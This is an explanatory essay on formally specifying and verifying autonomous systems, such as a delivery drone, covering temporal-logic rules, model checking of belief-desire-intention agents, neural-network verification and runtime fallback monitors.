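The engineers then list what examiners take for granted in people, such as common sense, some experience of life and the ability to recognise when a strange noise signals a problem. Next, they review the relevant laws and the circumstances that might justify breaking them. Finally, they examine the equipment. A cockpit may be designed for an operator who has hands, cannot press two distant switches at once and needs a moment to get oriented before taking over. The developers can let the software use the existing controls, add a second interface for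 it or replace the controls.

Requirements can leave out whatever does not apply to the system. For example, an autopilot used only at cruising altitude does not need to be able to land. Fisher and colleagues also think that certifiers can ignore some qualities that matter in people, such as aggression or a big ego. Ignoring them is reasonable for a programmed agent, but riskier for a language-model agent, whose behaviour researchers have to discover by observation.

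The procedure is better at finding gaps than at filling them, and it has to start from an existing licence. Nobody needs a licence to book a landing slot, so the engineers would have to get the requirements for that task elsewhere.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher and colleagues sort the decisions of an autonomous system into three layers. The reactions layer is low-level control, such as keeping the delivery aircraft level in a gust. The rules layer applies written rules, such as those on right of way. The principles layer takes over when the rules do not cover a situation, or when obeying them would do more harm than breaking them.

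Their example of justified rule-breaking is an uncrewed aircraft that is about to crash near a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. People live on the near side of the boundary, and the area beyond it is empty. The aircraft should clearly warn air traffic control and cross.

Allowing an agent to break rules in an emergency creates a hazard, because the agent may be wrong about the emergency. A delivery aircraft that mistakenly concluded its motor was failing could enter closed airspace unnecessarily. Its developers therefore have to specify when an exception applies, how the system can recognise such a situation and what it should do then.

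Requirements also have to rank the possible harms. Fisher and colleagues would have a falling drone aim for a pile of rubbish rather than the parked car beside it, and would count harm to a person as worse than any outcome in which nobody is hurt. A lexicographic ordering guarantees the second ranking because it considers lesser harms only when the options tie on more serious ones. Simply adding up the harms does not, since enough damaged cars could outweigh one injured pedestrian. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this ordering to motion planning. The planner first minimises violations of the most important rule, then uses lesser rules only to choose among the remaining plans.

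### A right-of-way rule in temporal logic

Before a machine can check software against a rule, somebody has to write the rule in a formal language. For behaviour over time, researchers mostly use temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □*p* | *p* holds now and at every later moment |
| ◇*p* | *p* holds now or at some later moment |
| *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or later, and *p* holds at every moment before that |
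| ◇[0,5] *p* | *p* holds at some moment in the next 5 seconds |

The first three belong to linear temporal logic, which treats time as a sequence of steps. The last comes from metric and signal temporal logic, which extend linear temporal logic to real time.

The current American rule for small drones is a convenient one to translate. The FAA wrote it for drones that stay within their operator's sight, which the delivery aircraft does not, but it is short. According to eCFR's *Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone must yield to all aircraft. It must give way to the other aircraft, and "may not pass over, under, or ahead of it unless well clear". That makes two formulas:

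□(*crossing* → *clear*)

□(*conflict* → ◇[0,5] *yielding*)

The first requirement is that the drone be well clear whenever it passes over, under or ahead of another aircraft. The second is that it begin to give way within five seconds of any conflict arising. Most of the work is in defining terms such as "well clear" and "conflict".

| Words in the rule | What the engineers must decide | One possible decision |
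|---|---|---|
| "all aircraft" | Whether to include other drones, and aircraft that the camera has missed | Include both |
| "give way" | When the duty begins, what satisfies it and how soon | If an aircraft within 1,200 m is on course to pass within 150 m, begin a turn that widens the gap within 5 seconds |
| "ahead" | How far ahead | Anywhere the other aircraft will reach in the next 30 seconds |
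| "well clear" | A distance, a time or both | 150 m in any direction |

Each of these decisions needs care. If "all aircraft" includes drones, two delivery drones that meet must each give way to the other. If it includes only aircraft that the camera has detected, a drone with a broken camera complies without giving way to anything. That section of the regulation does not define "well clear", and a fixed distance suits some traffic badly, since a fast aircraft can cover 150 metres in under two seconds. The rule does not mention passing behind another aircraft, so a literal translation would let the drone pass ten metres behind a helicopter. A separate paragraph forbids flying close enough to create a collision hazard, but it does not specify a distance either.

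*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) follows earlier work by Rizaldi and colleagues in separating codification, which gives a rule its logical form, from concretisation, which gives its terms a precise meaning. Here the codification took two lines. The concretisation, which neither the legislature nor the logic supplies, could determine whether two aircraft collide.

Sources of requirements sometimes conflict. ASSURE's *Right-of-way Rules*, from a university research group on drones, notes that a small drone must give way even to an aircraft that is overtaking it. Industry standards for drones instead suggest following the general rule for aircraft, under which the overtaking aircraft gives way. A drone with only a forward-facing camera could comply with the general rule but could not reliably give way to an aircraft overtaking it.

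The law may also change. Under the proposed rule for flights beyond the operator's sight, drones would have what an FAA notice calls "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position. The exceptions for airports, heliports and the most densely populated areas also extend to certain controlled airspace, as Ryan notes. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* recommends placing exceptions in the "if" part of a formula, which would give:

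□((*conflict* ∧ (*broadcasting* ∨ *using airport* ∨ *controlled airspace* ∨ *dense area*)) → ◇[0,5] *yielding*)

This translation is faithful, but it is dangerous if the drone's radio receiver fails. No aircraft will then appear to be broadcasting, and software that treats the lack of a signal as permission to continue will hold its course towards a helicopter that has the right of way. The engineers would need to add a requirement that the drone yields whenever it cannot confirm that its receiver works.

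### How far researchers have got with the rulebooks

The British Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and Sogokon and colleagues consider it impractical to formalise all of them. They describe a 2011 study in which Webster and colleagues formalised three passages. These require aircraft to turn right if they are approaching head-on and might collide, to turn left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and not to taxi without permission.

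Work on road traffic is more extensive. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, cites temporal-logic versions of the rules for motorways and intersections, and other researchers have done the same for ships. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) formalises British rules on junctions. Its formula for rule 170 requires a vehicle to give way if it is watching a road user at the junction and that road user is crossing. A vehicle that never watched anybody would satisfy this formula without giving way. As in the example of the drone with the broken camera, a second requirement is needed, in this case that the vehicle watch for road users.

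Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance technology, concentrated on giving exact meanings to a few common-sense rules. One is not to hit anyone from behind. They turned it into a minimum gap between two cars:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*f² / 2*B*

The rear car travels at *v*ᵣ and the front car at *v*f. The rear driver takes a time *ρ* to respond, may accelerate at up to *a* in the meantime, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The front car brakes at up to *B*. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second, *ρ* is one second, *a* is 2 metres per second squared and *B* is 8. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 4, the safe gap is 56.5 metres, and if it can be relied on to brake at 6, the gap is 36.3 metres. The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose the braking rate, and a cautious choice lengthens the gap, which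 makes it easier for other cars to cut in. Sogokon and colleagues also report a criticism that the whole approach aims to keep the automated car from causing an accident more than to prevent accidents altogether.

Automatic translation may speed up the codification. In 2020 Fisher and colleagues called it hopeless to expect the programs then available to turn existing standards into clean and complete formal specifications. Researchers have since tried language models. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (2025) describes one such framework, TR2MTL, which converts traffic rules into metric temporal logic. Even a perfect translator, though, could not supply a distance that a rule leaves out. The survey also describes defeasible deontic logic, an alternative to temporal logic that represents obligations, permissions and prohibitions directly and allows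 one rule to override another. This suits legal texts full of exceptions, although engineers still have to define the terms.

### An empty sky has no conflicts

A precise requirement can still be a bad one. Fisher and colleagues imagine an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts:

□¬*conflict*

The system could comply by grounding every aircraft. This is vacuous satisfaction, in which a system meets a requirement only because the situation the requirement covers never arises. The delivery aircraft could likewise meet its 150-metre requirement by staying in the depot.

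Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, discuss an older version from computer science. Two programs must never use a shared resource at the same time, and a design in which neither ever uses it meets that requirement. The solution is to add that every program that asks for the resource eventually gets it. For air traffic control, the equivalent is to grant every take-off request within a reasonable time, apart from stated exceptions:

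□((*request* ∧ ¬*exception*) → ◇[0,*T*] *take-off*)

Grounding all the aircraft now breaks the second requirement as soon as a request has waited longer than *T*. But an engineer or a learning algorithm could still satisfy both formulas without handling any traffic, by making requests so difficult to submit that none arrived. Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to state how busy a system should be, including the number of aircraft it must be able to handle. The exceptions need similar attention, because a system that classed every cloudy day as an exception could ground most of the air traffic in Britain without breaking the requirement.

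### What an observation can settle

Manna and Pnueli sort requirements into classes, partly to give specifiers a checklist of the types a system might need. The classes also differ in what an observer could establish by watching the system for a limited time. In the table, *p* and *q* describe the situation at a single moment.

| Class | Formula | Example | Can a finite record refute it? | Can a finite record confirm it? |
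|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | □*p* | The aircraft is always at least 150 m from others | Yes | No |
| Guarantee | ◇*p* | The aircraft delivers its parcel | No | Yes |
| Response | □(*p* → ◇*q*) | Every slot request eventually gets an answer | No | No |
| Persistence | ◇□*p* | The aircraft's position error eventually falls below 3 m and stays there | No | No |

A single approach to within 100 metres refutes the safety property, but a thousand clean flights cannot confirm it, because the next one might violate it. The guarantee property can be confirmed by a single success, but no finite run without one refutes it. The response property can be neither confirmed nor refuted this way, because an unanswered request might still be answered tomorrow, and a service that has answered every request so far may fail to answer the next. Manna and Pnueli called this third class "recurrence", with □◇*p*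 ("*p* happens again and again") as its standard formula. Manna's later teaching material uses the name "response" (*CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, 2009).

Most common requirements are safety properties, the kind that an observer can refute. The documentation for Spot, a set of programs for working with temporal logic, classifies 55 frequently used specification patterns as 37 safety properties, 12 recurrence properties, one guarantee property, one persistence property and four in mixed classes.

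The older and broader division is between safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined both ideas precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They treat a run of a system as an infinite sequence of states, with the last state repeated forever if the system stops, and a property as the set of runs that satisfy it.

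- *P* is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into *P*.
- *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning whatever has some continuation that puts the run in *P*.

The guarantee, response and persistence examples in the table are all liveness properties. An observer who has seen only part of a run can never conclude that the run violates them, because the required behaviour may still occur.

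Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. To prove this for a property *P*, let *S* contain every run whose finite beginnings can all be continued into *P*. This is the smallest safety property that contains *P*. Let *L* contain all the runs in *P* and all the runs outside *S*. A run that is in both *S* and *L* must be in *P*, so *P* = *S* ∩ *L*. *L* is a liveness property because every finite beginning can be continued into *L*. If some continuation is in *P*, it is also in *L*. If none is, every continuation falls outside *S* and is therefore in *L*.

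The delivery aircraft's requirement to "stay clear of other aircraft until landing", written *clear* U *landed*, has a safety part and a liveness part. The safety part is that the aircraft never comes too close to another before it lands. Engineers can prove this by showing that the aircraft starts clear and that no step of its program changes that. The liveness part is that the aircraft eventually lands. To prove this, they need a measure of the remaining distance to the goal that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever.

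In formal verification, "safety" has a narrower meaning than it does for a certifier. The requirement that an aircraft eventually land after a motor failure is a liveness property, but people on the ground would call it a safety requirement. Sogokon and colleagues note that safety specifications in industry often include goals the system must reach and deadlines it must meet.

Deadlines make a great practical difference. Without one, the landing-site service could leave an aircraft circling until its battery ran out and still not have broken its promise of an eventual answer. Compare:

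□(*request* → ◇[0,30] *answer*)

Adding a 30-second deadline makes the requirement a safety property, because once 30 seconds pass without an answer, nothing the service does afterwards can repair the failure. A small program on board can check the requirement during flight by starting a clock at each request. Somebody has to justify the 30 seconds, and a limit that ignored ordinary network delays would produce constant false alarms. The version without a deadline remains useful early in a design, before anyone knows how fast the network will be.

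### Possibility, chance, knowledge and strategy

Some requirements concern what could happen as well as what does, such as "At every moment, it is still possible to get back to the depot." Linear temporal logic cannot express this requirement, because each formula applies to a single course of events. A related language, computation tree logic, covers all the courses that branch off from each moment, and the requirement can be written in it as AG EF *home*. The record of one flight cannot establish that the requirement holds, since an aircraft that delivered its parcel and landed safely may have spent several minutes unable to get back to the depot.

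Probabilistic properties specify how often something must happen. For example, P≥0.999(◇[0,600] *landed*) requires the aircraft to land within ten minutes with a probability of at least 99.9%. One late landing does not refute this, and an assessor would need many flights to estimate the probability. Aviation authorities often set targets in this form. Sogokon and colleagues quote FAA guidance under which the acceptable risk from drones should be no more restrictive than the accepted fatality rates in general aviation, which is mostly private flying.

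Epistemic properties concern what an agent knows. The formula □(*descending* → K *pad free*) requires the delivery aircraft to know that the pad is free whenever it descends. In this logic, an agent knows something only if it is true in every situation compatible with the agent's information. An aircraft that only guesses that the pad is free and descends violates the requirement, even if the guess is right. A certifier who cares why a system acted can use such formulas to rule out success by luck.

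Strategic properties concern what an agent can bring about whatever the others do. ⟨⟨*drone*⟩⟩□*clear* means that the drone has a strategy that keeps it clear of every other aircraft, even an uncooperative one. For a slow drone this is probably false, because a fast aircraft that kept turning towards it would eventually catch it. Its makers can therefore promise separation only if they make assumptions about how other aircraft fly.

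### Promises with conditions

People easily overlook the need for assumptions because they make them without noticing. Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a wall. A program that builds controllers from specifications will allow for the worst case, including walls that move and hit the robot, and will report that no controller can meet this requirement. It succeeds once somebody adds the assumption that walls don't move.

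An assume-guarantee contract states such conditions openly. It has two parts, an assumption *A* about the component's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its behaviour, and the component must satisfy *A* → *G*. ("Guarantee" here means any promised behaviour, and has nothing to do with the guarantee class of formulas.) Two components of the delivery aircraft might have these contracts:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
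|---|---|---|
| Detector | Visibility is at least 5 km | It reports every aircraft by the time the aircraft is 1,200 m away |
| Avoidance software | It receives a report of every aircraft by 1,200 m, and closing speeds do not exceed 70 m/s | The drone stays at least 150 m from every other aircraft |

To compose the detector and the avoidance software, the engineers compare the guarantee of each with the assumptions of the other. The detector's guarantee covers the report that the avoidance software needs, so the engineers can drop that assumption. The remaining assumptions apply to the whole aircraft. If visibility is at least 5 kilometres and closing speeds stay within 70 metres per second, the drone keeps its 150-metre separation. This follows from the detection-range theorem, given the drone's 15 seconds to react and get out of the way.

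Now a helicopter approaches at a closing speed of 90 metres per second. The detector reports it at 1,200 metres, as its contract requires. The gap could close in 13.3 seconds, before the drone has finished its manoeuvre, and the two could collide. The avoidance software's contract does not cover such speeds. Its assumption *A* is false, so *A* → *G* is true whatever the software does, which is another case of vacuous satisfaction. Neither component has broken its contract, so testing each against its contract would not reveal the problem.

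Someone must therefore be responsible for each leftover assumption. The operator could keep the drone out of areas with fast traffic, which would make the speed limit part of the operational design domain. The developers could also program the software to land the drone early when it measures traffic moving faster than 70 metres per second, but that would help only if the measurement came soon enough. For the helicopter at 90 metres per second, the detector would have needed a range of 1,500 metres.

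Contracts can also depend on each other. The aircraft's contract may guarantee that it leaves the pad on time provided that the landing-site service never double-books it, while the service's contract guarantees no double-booking provided that aircraft leave on time. This circular dependence is sound if neither side may break its guarantee until after the other has broken one, because then neither can be the first to fail. The same reasoning fails for liveness. If each side guarantees to confirm a slot once the other has confirmed it, both can wait forever without violating their contracts. Rules about the order of messages have to prevent this.

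### Requirements that nobody can write down yet

Assumptions about people cause the most trouble. Under the Highway Code, drivers should not pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down, so whether a car has complied depends partly on what the other driver chooses to do. The right goal can also be unclear. An automated car in a crowded market square could wait until nobody is in front of it, which endangers no one but could take hours. A human driver would creep forward and rely on people to step aside, but no standard specifies how much pressure on pedestrians is acceptable.

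For some systems, the requirement exists only as a collection of examples. Radiologists can label thousands of scans without being able to list the features that led to each label, and a program trained on the scans has to match those unstated judgements. The delivery aircraft's detector has a milder version of the problem, because its working definition of a helicopter is whatever the photographs' labellers called one. In a robot swarm, engineers can specify each robot in the usual way, but the group behaviour that people care about emerges from interactions that no single robot's specification describes. Language-model agents have such open-ended tasks that their developers may not know in advance what they will have to specify.

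Requirements can also refer directly to human ability. Sogokon and colleagues judge that a requirement to perform as well as a pilot of a certain skill cannot currently be formalised. The new UN rules for driverless vehicles similarly require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer can translate parts of this requirement, such as a safe following distance, into temporal logic. For the rest, an assessor has to judge from the vehicle's behaviour whether a competent driver would have done better.

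## What can be proved about one agent's decisions?

Engineers can write a requirement in temporal logic and then try to prove that a program meets it in every situation it might face, including ones no tester would think of. This is often feasible for the part of the delivery aircraft that chooses whether to fly on, turn away or land, because that part has few options. But the proof covers only the program, and much of what can go wrong lies outside it.

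### Model checking a small program

Bakar and Selamat reviewed 231 studies of agent verification in 2018 and found that model checking was the most common technique. Theorem proving was the next most common formal method.

Suppose the delivery aircraft's decision program has four modes and picks the next one every second:

| Current mode | If the detector reports a conflict | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
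| Cruise | Avoid | Descend if the landing site has granted a slot, otherwise stay in cruise |
| Avoid | Stay in avoid | Cruise |
| Descend | Land | Land |
| Landed | Stay landed | Stay landed |

The engineers want to prove that whenever the detector reports a conflict in flight, the aircraft is in avoid mode one second later.

They first give the model checker a system model, which lists every state the program can be in and every step between states. A state here combines the mode with whether the detector is reporting a conflict, which makes eight states. The model includes a step for each way conflicts and slots might turn up, so the search tries them all without having to predict when they will.

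The model checker then negates the requirement so that it can look for a violation. The negation is that at some moment the detector reports a conflict in flight, and one second later the aircraft is not in avoid mode. The tool builds an automaton from this negation, which is a simple machine that follows the program's run. *LTL Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) compares it to a watchdog. The automaton here starts in an "idle" state, moves to "alert" when a conflict appears in flight, and moves to "error" if the next mode is not avoid.

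Next, the tool combines the program and the watchdog into a product automaton, whose states are pairs: one state of the program and one of the watchdog. There are 24 conceivable pairs. Starting from an aircraft in cruise with no conflict, the search can reach ten of them, and two of those are errors. The tool reports a path to an error as a counterexample:

| Time | Program | Watchdog |
|---|---|---|
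| 0 s | Cruise, no conflict, slot granted | Idle |
| 1 s | Descend, conflict reported | Alert |
| 2 s | Landed | Error |

The program ignores conflicts while descending. If the engineers change it to enter avoid mode when a conflict occurs during descent, the search reaches eight pairs and finds no errors, which proves that this model meets the requirement.

The method works because a program and a specification both describe sets of runs, as Vardi explains in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Linear Temporal Logic*. A system *M* satisfies a requirement *φ* exactly when

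runs(*M*) ∩ runs(¬*φ*) = ∅

and the product automaton contains precisely the runs in that intersection.

A requirement without a deadline, such as "the aircraft eventually lands", needs a different search, because only an infinite run can violate it. In a finite model, such a run must end up in a loop, so the tool looks for a reachable loop that never includes landing. The repaired program has one, since it stays in avoid mode as long as the detector reports a conflict. The engineers would have to assume that traffic eventually clears, or program the aircraft to land somewhere else when its battery runs low.

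Model checking searches a system's possible states automatically, but the number of states doubles with each added yes-or-no variable. Twenty variables allow about a million states, and forty allow about a trillion. This "state explosion" is the main practical limit on model checking.

### Theorem proving and static analysis

In theorem proving, a person builds a logical proof using a program called a proof assistant, which checks every step. One proof can cover infinitely many cases. The detection-range formula *R* = *vT* + *d*, for instance, holds for every closing speed, so nobody has to test speeds one by one. Platzer and Clarke used a proof assistant designed for systems that combine software with physical motion to show that a particular roundabout manoeuvre always keeps two aircraft from colliding.

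Proof takes a lot of labour. The team that verified seL4, a small operating-system kernel, in 2009 needed roughly 20 person-years of proof work for about 8,700 lines of code.

Static analysis takes much less effort and usually proves much less. An analyser examines a program's text without running it and works out the range of values each variable could take. Suppose the avoidance software divides the distance to another aircraft by the closing speed to find the time left. If the analyser finds that the closing speed could be anywhere from 0 to 90 metres per second, it warns of a possible division by zero. This may be a false alarm if an earlier line excludes zero in a way that the ranges do not capture. Engineers can use such tools on very large programs to rule out whole classes of software crash, but this does not show that the software will turn the aircraft the right way.

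### Proving why an agent acted

Fisher, Dennis and Webster, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, show how to prove facts about why an agent acted. Their method applies to rational agents, which programmers write in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) language. Besides beliefs and goals, such a program contains a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals, and a list of actions. One plan for the delivery aircraft might be:

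- **Event:** the agent acquires the belief that there is a conflict.
- **Condition:** it believes that it is cruising.
- **Actions:** ask the route planner for a way round, and switch to avoid mode.

An intention is a goal that the agent is actively pursuing.

Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) is a model checker for BDI programs. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, presented it as the first comprehensive approach to verifying them. AJPF runs the agent's own code, rather than a separate model of the agent, inside a modified Java virtual machine. Wherever something could go two ways, such as an alert arriving or not, it explores both. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because engineers can check the same code that the agent will run, and can do so beforehand, without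 slowing the agent down.

AJPF's version of temporal logic has extra operators for what an agent believes (B), intends (I) and does (A). An engineer can write

□(A *leave route* → B *conflict*)

to require that the aircraft never leave its route unless it believes there is a conflict. Strictly, a proof of this formula shows only that the belief is present when the agent acts. The plans provide the causal link, because the agent cannot start a plan whose condition is false.

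A more general requirement is that an agent never intend anything that it believes will end badly:

B(*φ* → ◇*bad*) → □¬I*φ*

Fisher, Dennis and Webster consider the agent's intentions the most important thing to verify about an autonomous system's safety. Certifiers assume that a pilot has good intentions, but they can check the intentions of a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent.

### The uncrewed-aircraft studies

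Webster, Fisher and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft in *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), using the three rules of the air described earlier. They wrote a simple version of the agent for SPIN, a conventional model checker, which took milliseconds to check a rule. They also wrote a BDI version with 44 plans, and AJPF took minutes or hours to check a rule on it.

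To test whether AJPF would catch a typical programming mistake, researchers removed the priority the agent gave to collision avoidance over navigation. AJPF found the fault, which near an aerodrome would make the agent begin a right turn to avoid an oncoming aircraft and then turn left to follow its route.

A larger study followed in 2014. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, formalised 23 properties. Some came from the Rules of the Air, and most of the others from interviews with experts about airmanship, the good judgement that people expect of a pilot. Four of them, slightly simplified, are:

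| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Avoid an aircraft on a collision course | □(B *intruder* → ◇B *avoiding*) |
| Do not taxi without clearance | □(B *taxiing* → B *clearance given*) |
| Check the fuel before taxiing | □(A *start taxiing* → B *fuel level known*) |
| Keep checking for instructions from air traffic control | □◇B *checked with control* |

The avoidance formula represents three rules, including the duty to take "all possible measures" to prevent a collision. The researchers justified this by pointing out that their agent's only measure was to switch to avoid mode. The formula has no deadline, so an agent that switched far too late would still satisfy it.

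The most instructive result was the discovery of an accidental bug. One property required the agent to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level, so that old readings would not accumulate. AJPF reported a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds. The agent received fuel readings at three points in a mission but deleted them at only two, so it could hold beliefs about two different fuel levels at once and approve a route without enough fuel to fly it. Flight simulator trials had missed the bug because the simulated aircraft always carried plenty of fuel. After the researchers added the missing deletion, AJPF confirmed the property over 365 states in 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds.

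Spending two hours to check one property of a small agent is practical, but the time grows quickly as programmers add plans and alerts. Dennis, Fisher and Webster, in *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, tried to reduce the checking time by having AJPF export its model of the agent to general-purpose checkers such as SPIN. Certifiers would also need evidence that AJPF works correctly before they could accept its results. The formal process for providing that evidence is called tool qualification.

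The 2014 study also checked a rule that the aircraft stay at least 500 feet from others. Until then, the agent's simulated surroundings had consisted only of sensor messages, so the researchers built a model with positions and speeds in which another aircraft approached head-on. AJPF confirmed the 500-foot separation for sensor ranges from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre.

At the longest range, the aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but came within 820 feet of each other in the same encounter in the flight simulator. The model had let the aircraft change direction instantly, and when the researchers gave it the simulator's turning rate, the separation fell to 929 feet. The agent obeyed the 500-foot rule in every version, but it would have met a 1,000-foot rule in the original model and broken it in the simulator.

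The added detail also made the proof less general. The detailed model covered only one type of encounter, whereas a model with a simple on-off alert covers every order in which alerts could arrive.

### From the agent's belief to the helicopter

For most of their checks, Webster, Cameron and colleagues assumed that the sensors were always accurate. The same assumption would be needed for the delivery aircraft. A model checker might prove that

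□(B *conflict* → ◇[0,1] B *avoiding*)

but the people in the helicopter need

□(distance to every other aircraft ≥ 150 m).

If the camera misses the helicopter, the agent has no belief that a conflict exists. The first formula is again vacuously satisfied, even though the aircraft flies straight on.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) deliberately limit their proofs to the agent's decisions. They prove □B¬*bad*, that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening, rather than the conventional □¬*bad*, that nothing bad ever happens. They argue that no model of the world is complete, and that a proof relying on one would contain assumptions its users might never find. They therefore prefer to verify the decisions alone and state the assumptions about the world separately.

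For the delivery aircraft, engineers would have to connect three claims, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If there is a conflict, the agent believes so by the time the other aircraft is 1,200 m away | Flight tests of the detector in all permitted weather, its miss rate on new images, and tests with faults such as a dirty lens |
| If the agent believes there is a conflict, it switches to avoid mode within one second | Model checking of the agent's code |
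| If it switches to avoid mode, the aircraft gets out of the way in the time that remains | Mathematical analysis of the flight controls, and flight tests in wind with a full load |

Suppose the aircraft meets a conflict once in 100 flight hours and the detector misses one conflict in 1,000. The aircraft will then fail to react about once in 100,000 hours, whatever the engineers prove about the agent. A second sensor could improve that figure. Webster, Fisher and colleagues added probabilities to their model in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Probabilities can represent unreliable sensors, but someone still has to measure how unreliable the sensors are.

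The proof is still valuable because it rules out the agent registering a helicopter and continuing anyway. After an accident, investigators could concentrate on the sensors and the flight controls.

### Proofs about neural networks

The delivery aircraft's detector is a trained neural network, with no plans or beliefs to check. But it is a mathematical function, so researchers can try to prove that every input within one range produces an output within another. For image classifiers, the usual requirement is local robustness. If the network correctly labels a particular photograph "helicopter", it must still give that label after any small change to the brightness of the photograph's pixels.

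Many tools pass ranges of values through the network, layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might have one input *x* between −1 and 1, two hidden units, max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and an output *y* that is their sum. The requirement is that *y* stay below 1.5. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the tool calculates that *y* lies between 0 and 2, which is correct but too imprecise to prove the requirement.

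The tool then splits the problem into two cases, which together complete the proof. If *x* is positive, the second unit is 0 and *y* is at most 1. If *x* is negative, the first unit is 0 and *y* is again at most 1. A network with thousands of units can require an enormous number of splits, so tools often run out of time.

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, shows what researchers are attempting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems. In 2026 there were 13 tools and 30 sets, with 3,618 individual problems, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The networks varied greatly in size:

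| Purpose of the network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Controller whose stability the tools must prove | 275 | 6 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| General image classification | 138 million | 150,000 |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set, and a tool may fail to solve them. The largest network dates from the 2022 competition, but the range of properties has grown more recently. In 2026 the organisers introduced a specification format that can describe relations between two networks. Engineers could use it to ask whether a detector still gives the same outputs after they convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA's process for learned components includes this check.

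This approach works best when an engineer can state the requirement in terms of the network's inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five inputs, including the distance and speed of the other aircraft. An engineer can therefore define "straight ahead and approaching" as a set of ranges, and require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" within them.

Nobody can define "every image that contains a helicopter" as ranges of pixel brightness. Local robustness covers only images close to existing photographs, and a helicopter in front of a low sun may not resemble any of them. One VNN-COMP benchmark partly solves this by including a second network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The proof then has to cover five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but it applies to real images only if the generator is realistic.

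A correct proof may not describe the network exactly as it runs, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the limit can count as valid or invalid depending on the numerical details of how the software runs the network.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can also use runtime verification, in which a monitor checks the system's events against a formal property while the system is running. The monitor needs no access to the system's internals, so it can be used with a neural network as easily as with a BDI program. But it checks only the current run, and a warning is useful only if something can still be done.

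In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally flies the aircraft while a simple controller that engineers have verified stands by, and a switch transfers control to the simple one when necessary. On the delivery aircraft, the complex controller might be a neural network that finds efficient routes around traffic, while the simple one turns away and descends. The engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the switch.

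The switch has to act while the simple controller can still succeed. Let *v* be the closing speed, *d* the required separation, *T*ₛ the time the simple controller needs to get clear, and *τ* the time between checks. The switch must act at the first check that finds the other aircraft within

*R*ₛ = *v*(*T*ₛ + *τ*) + *d*.

The fallback must take over at 1,060 metres if the closing speed is 70 metres per second, the aircraft needs 12 seconds to get clear, checks are one second apart and the separation is 150 metres. The detector reports aircraft at 1,200 metres, so the neural network would have only two seconds to deal with the conflict before the fallback took over. The network would be of little use without a better camera or a faster fallback.

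Like an independent sensor, this arrangement could make the failure of a learned component less severe, provided that the switch does not depend on the same faulty information. Monitoring can still come too late, however:

| Failure | When the monitor can detect it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft comes within 150 m of a helicopter | After the separation has gone | Predict the distance, as the switch does |
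| The camera misses a helicopter | Never, if the monitor uses the same camera | An independent sensor |
| A helicopter rises from behind a building 500 m away | Immediately, but the simple controller needs 990 m | Slower flight, or routes away from such buildings |
| The battery has too little charge for the return flight | After the last chance to turn back | Compare the charge with the distance home throughout the flight |
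| The aircraft releases its parcel above a pedestrian | After the parcel has started to fall | Require the check before the release |

### If proofs become cheap

AI systems have begun to write machine-checked proofs about software. A proof assistant reduces the risk of relying on these proofs because it rejects any invalid step, whoever wrote it. In February 2026, Leonardo de Moura, creator of the proof assistant Lean, described how an AI agent had rewritten the widely used compression library zlib in Lean with little human guidance. The work included a proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. If such proofs become routine, engineers could reverify the delivery aircraft's agent after every change to its code.

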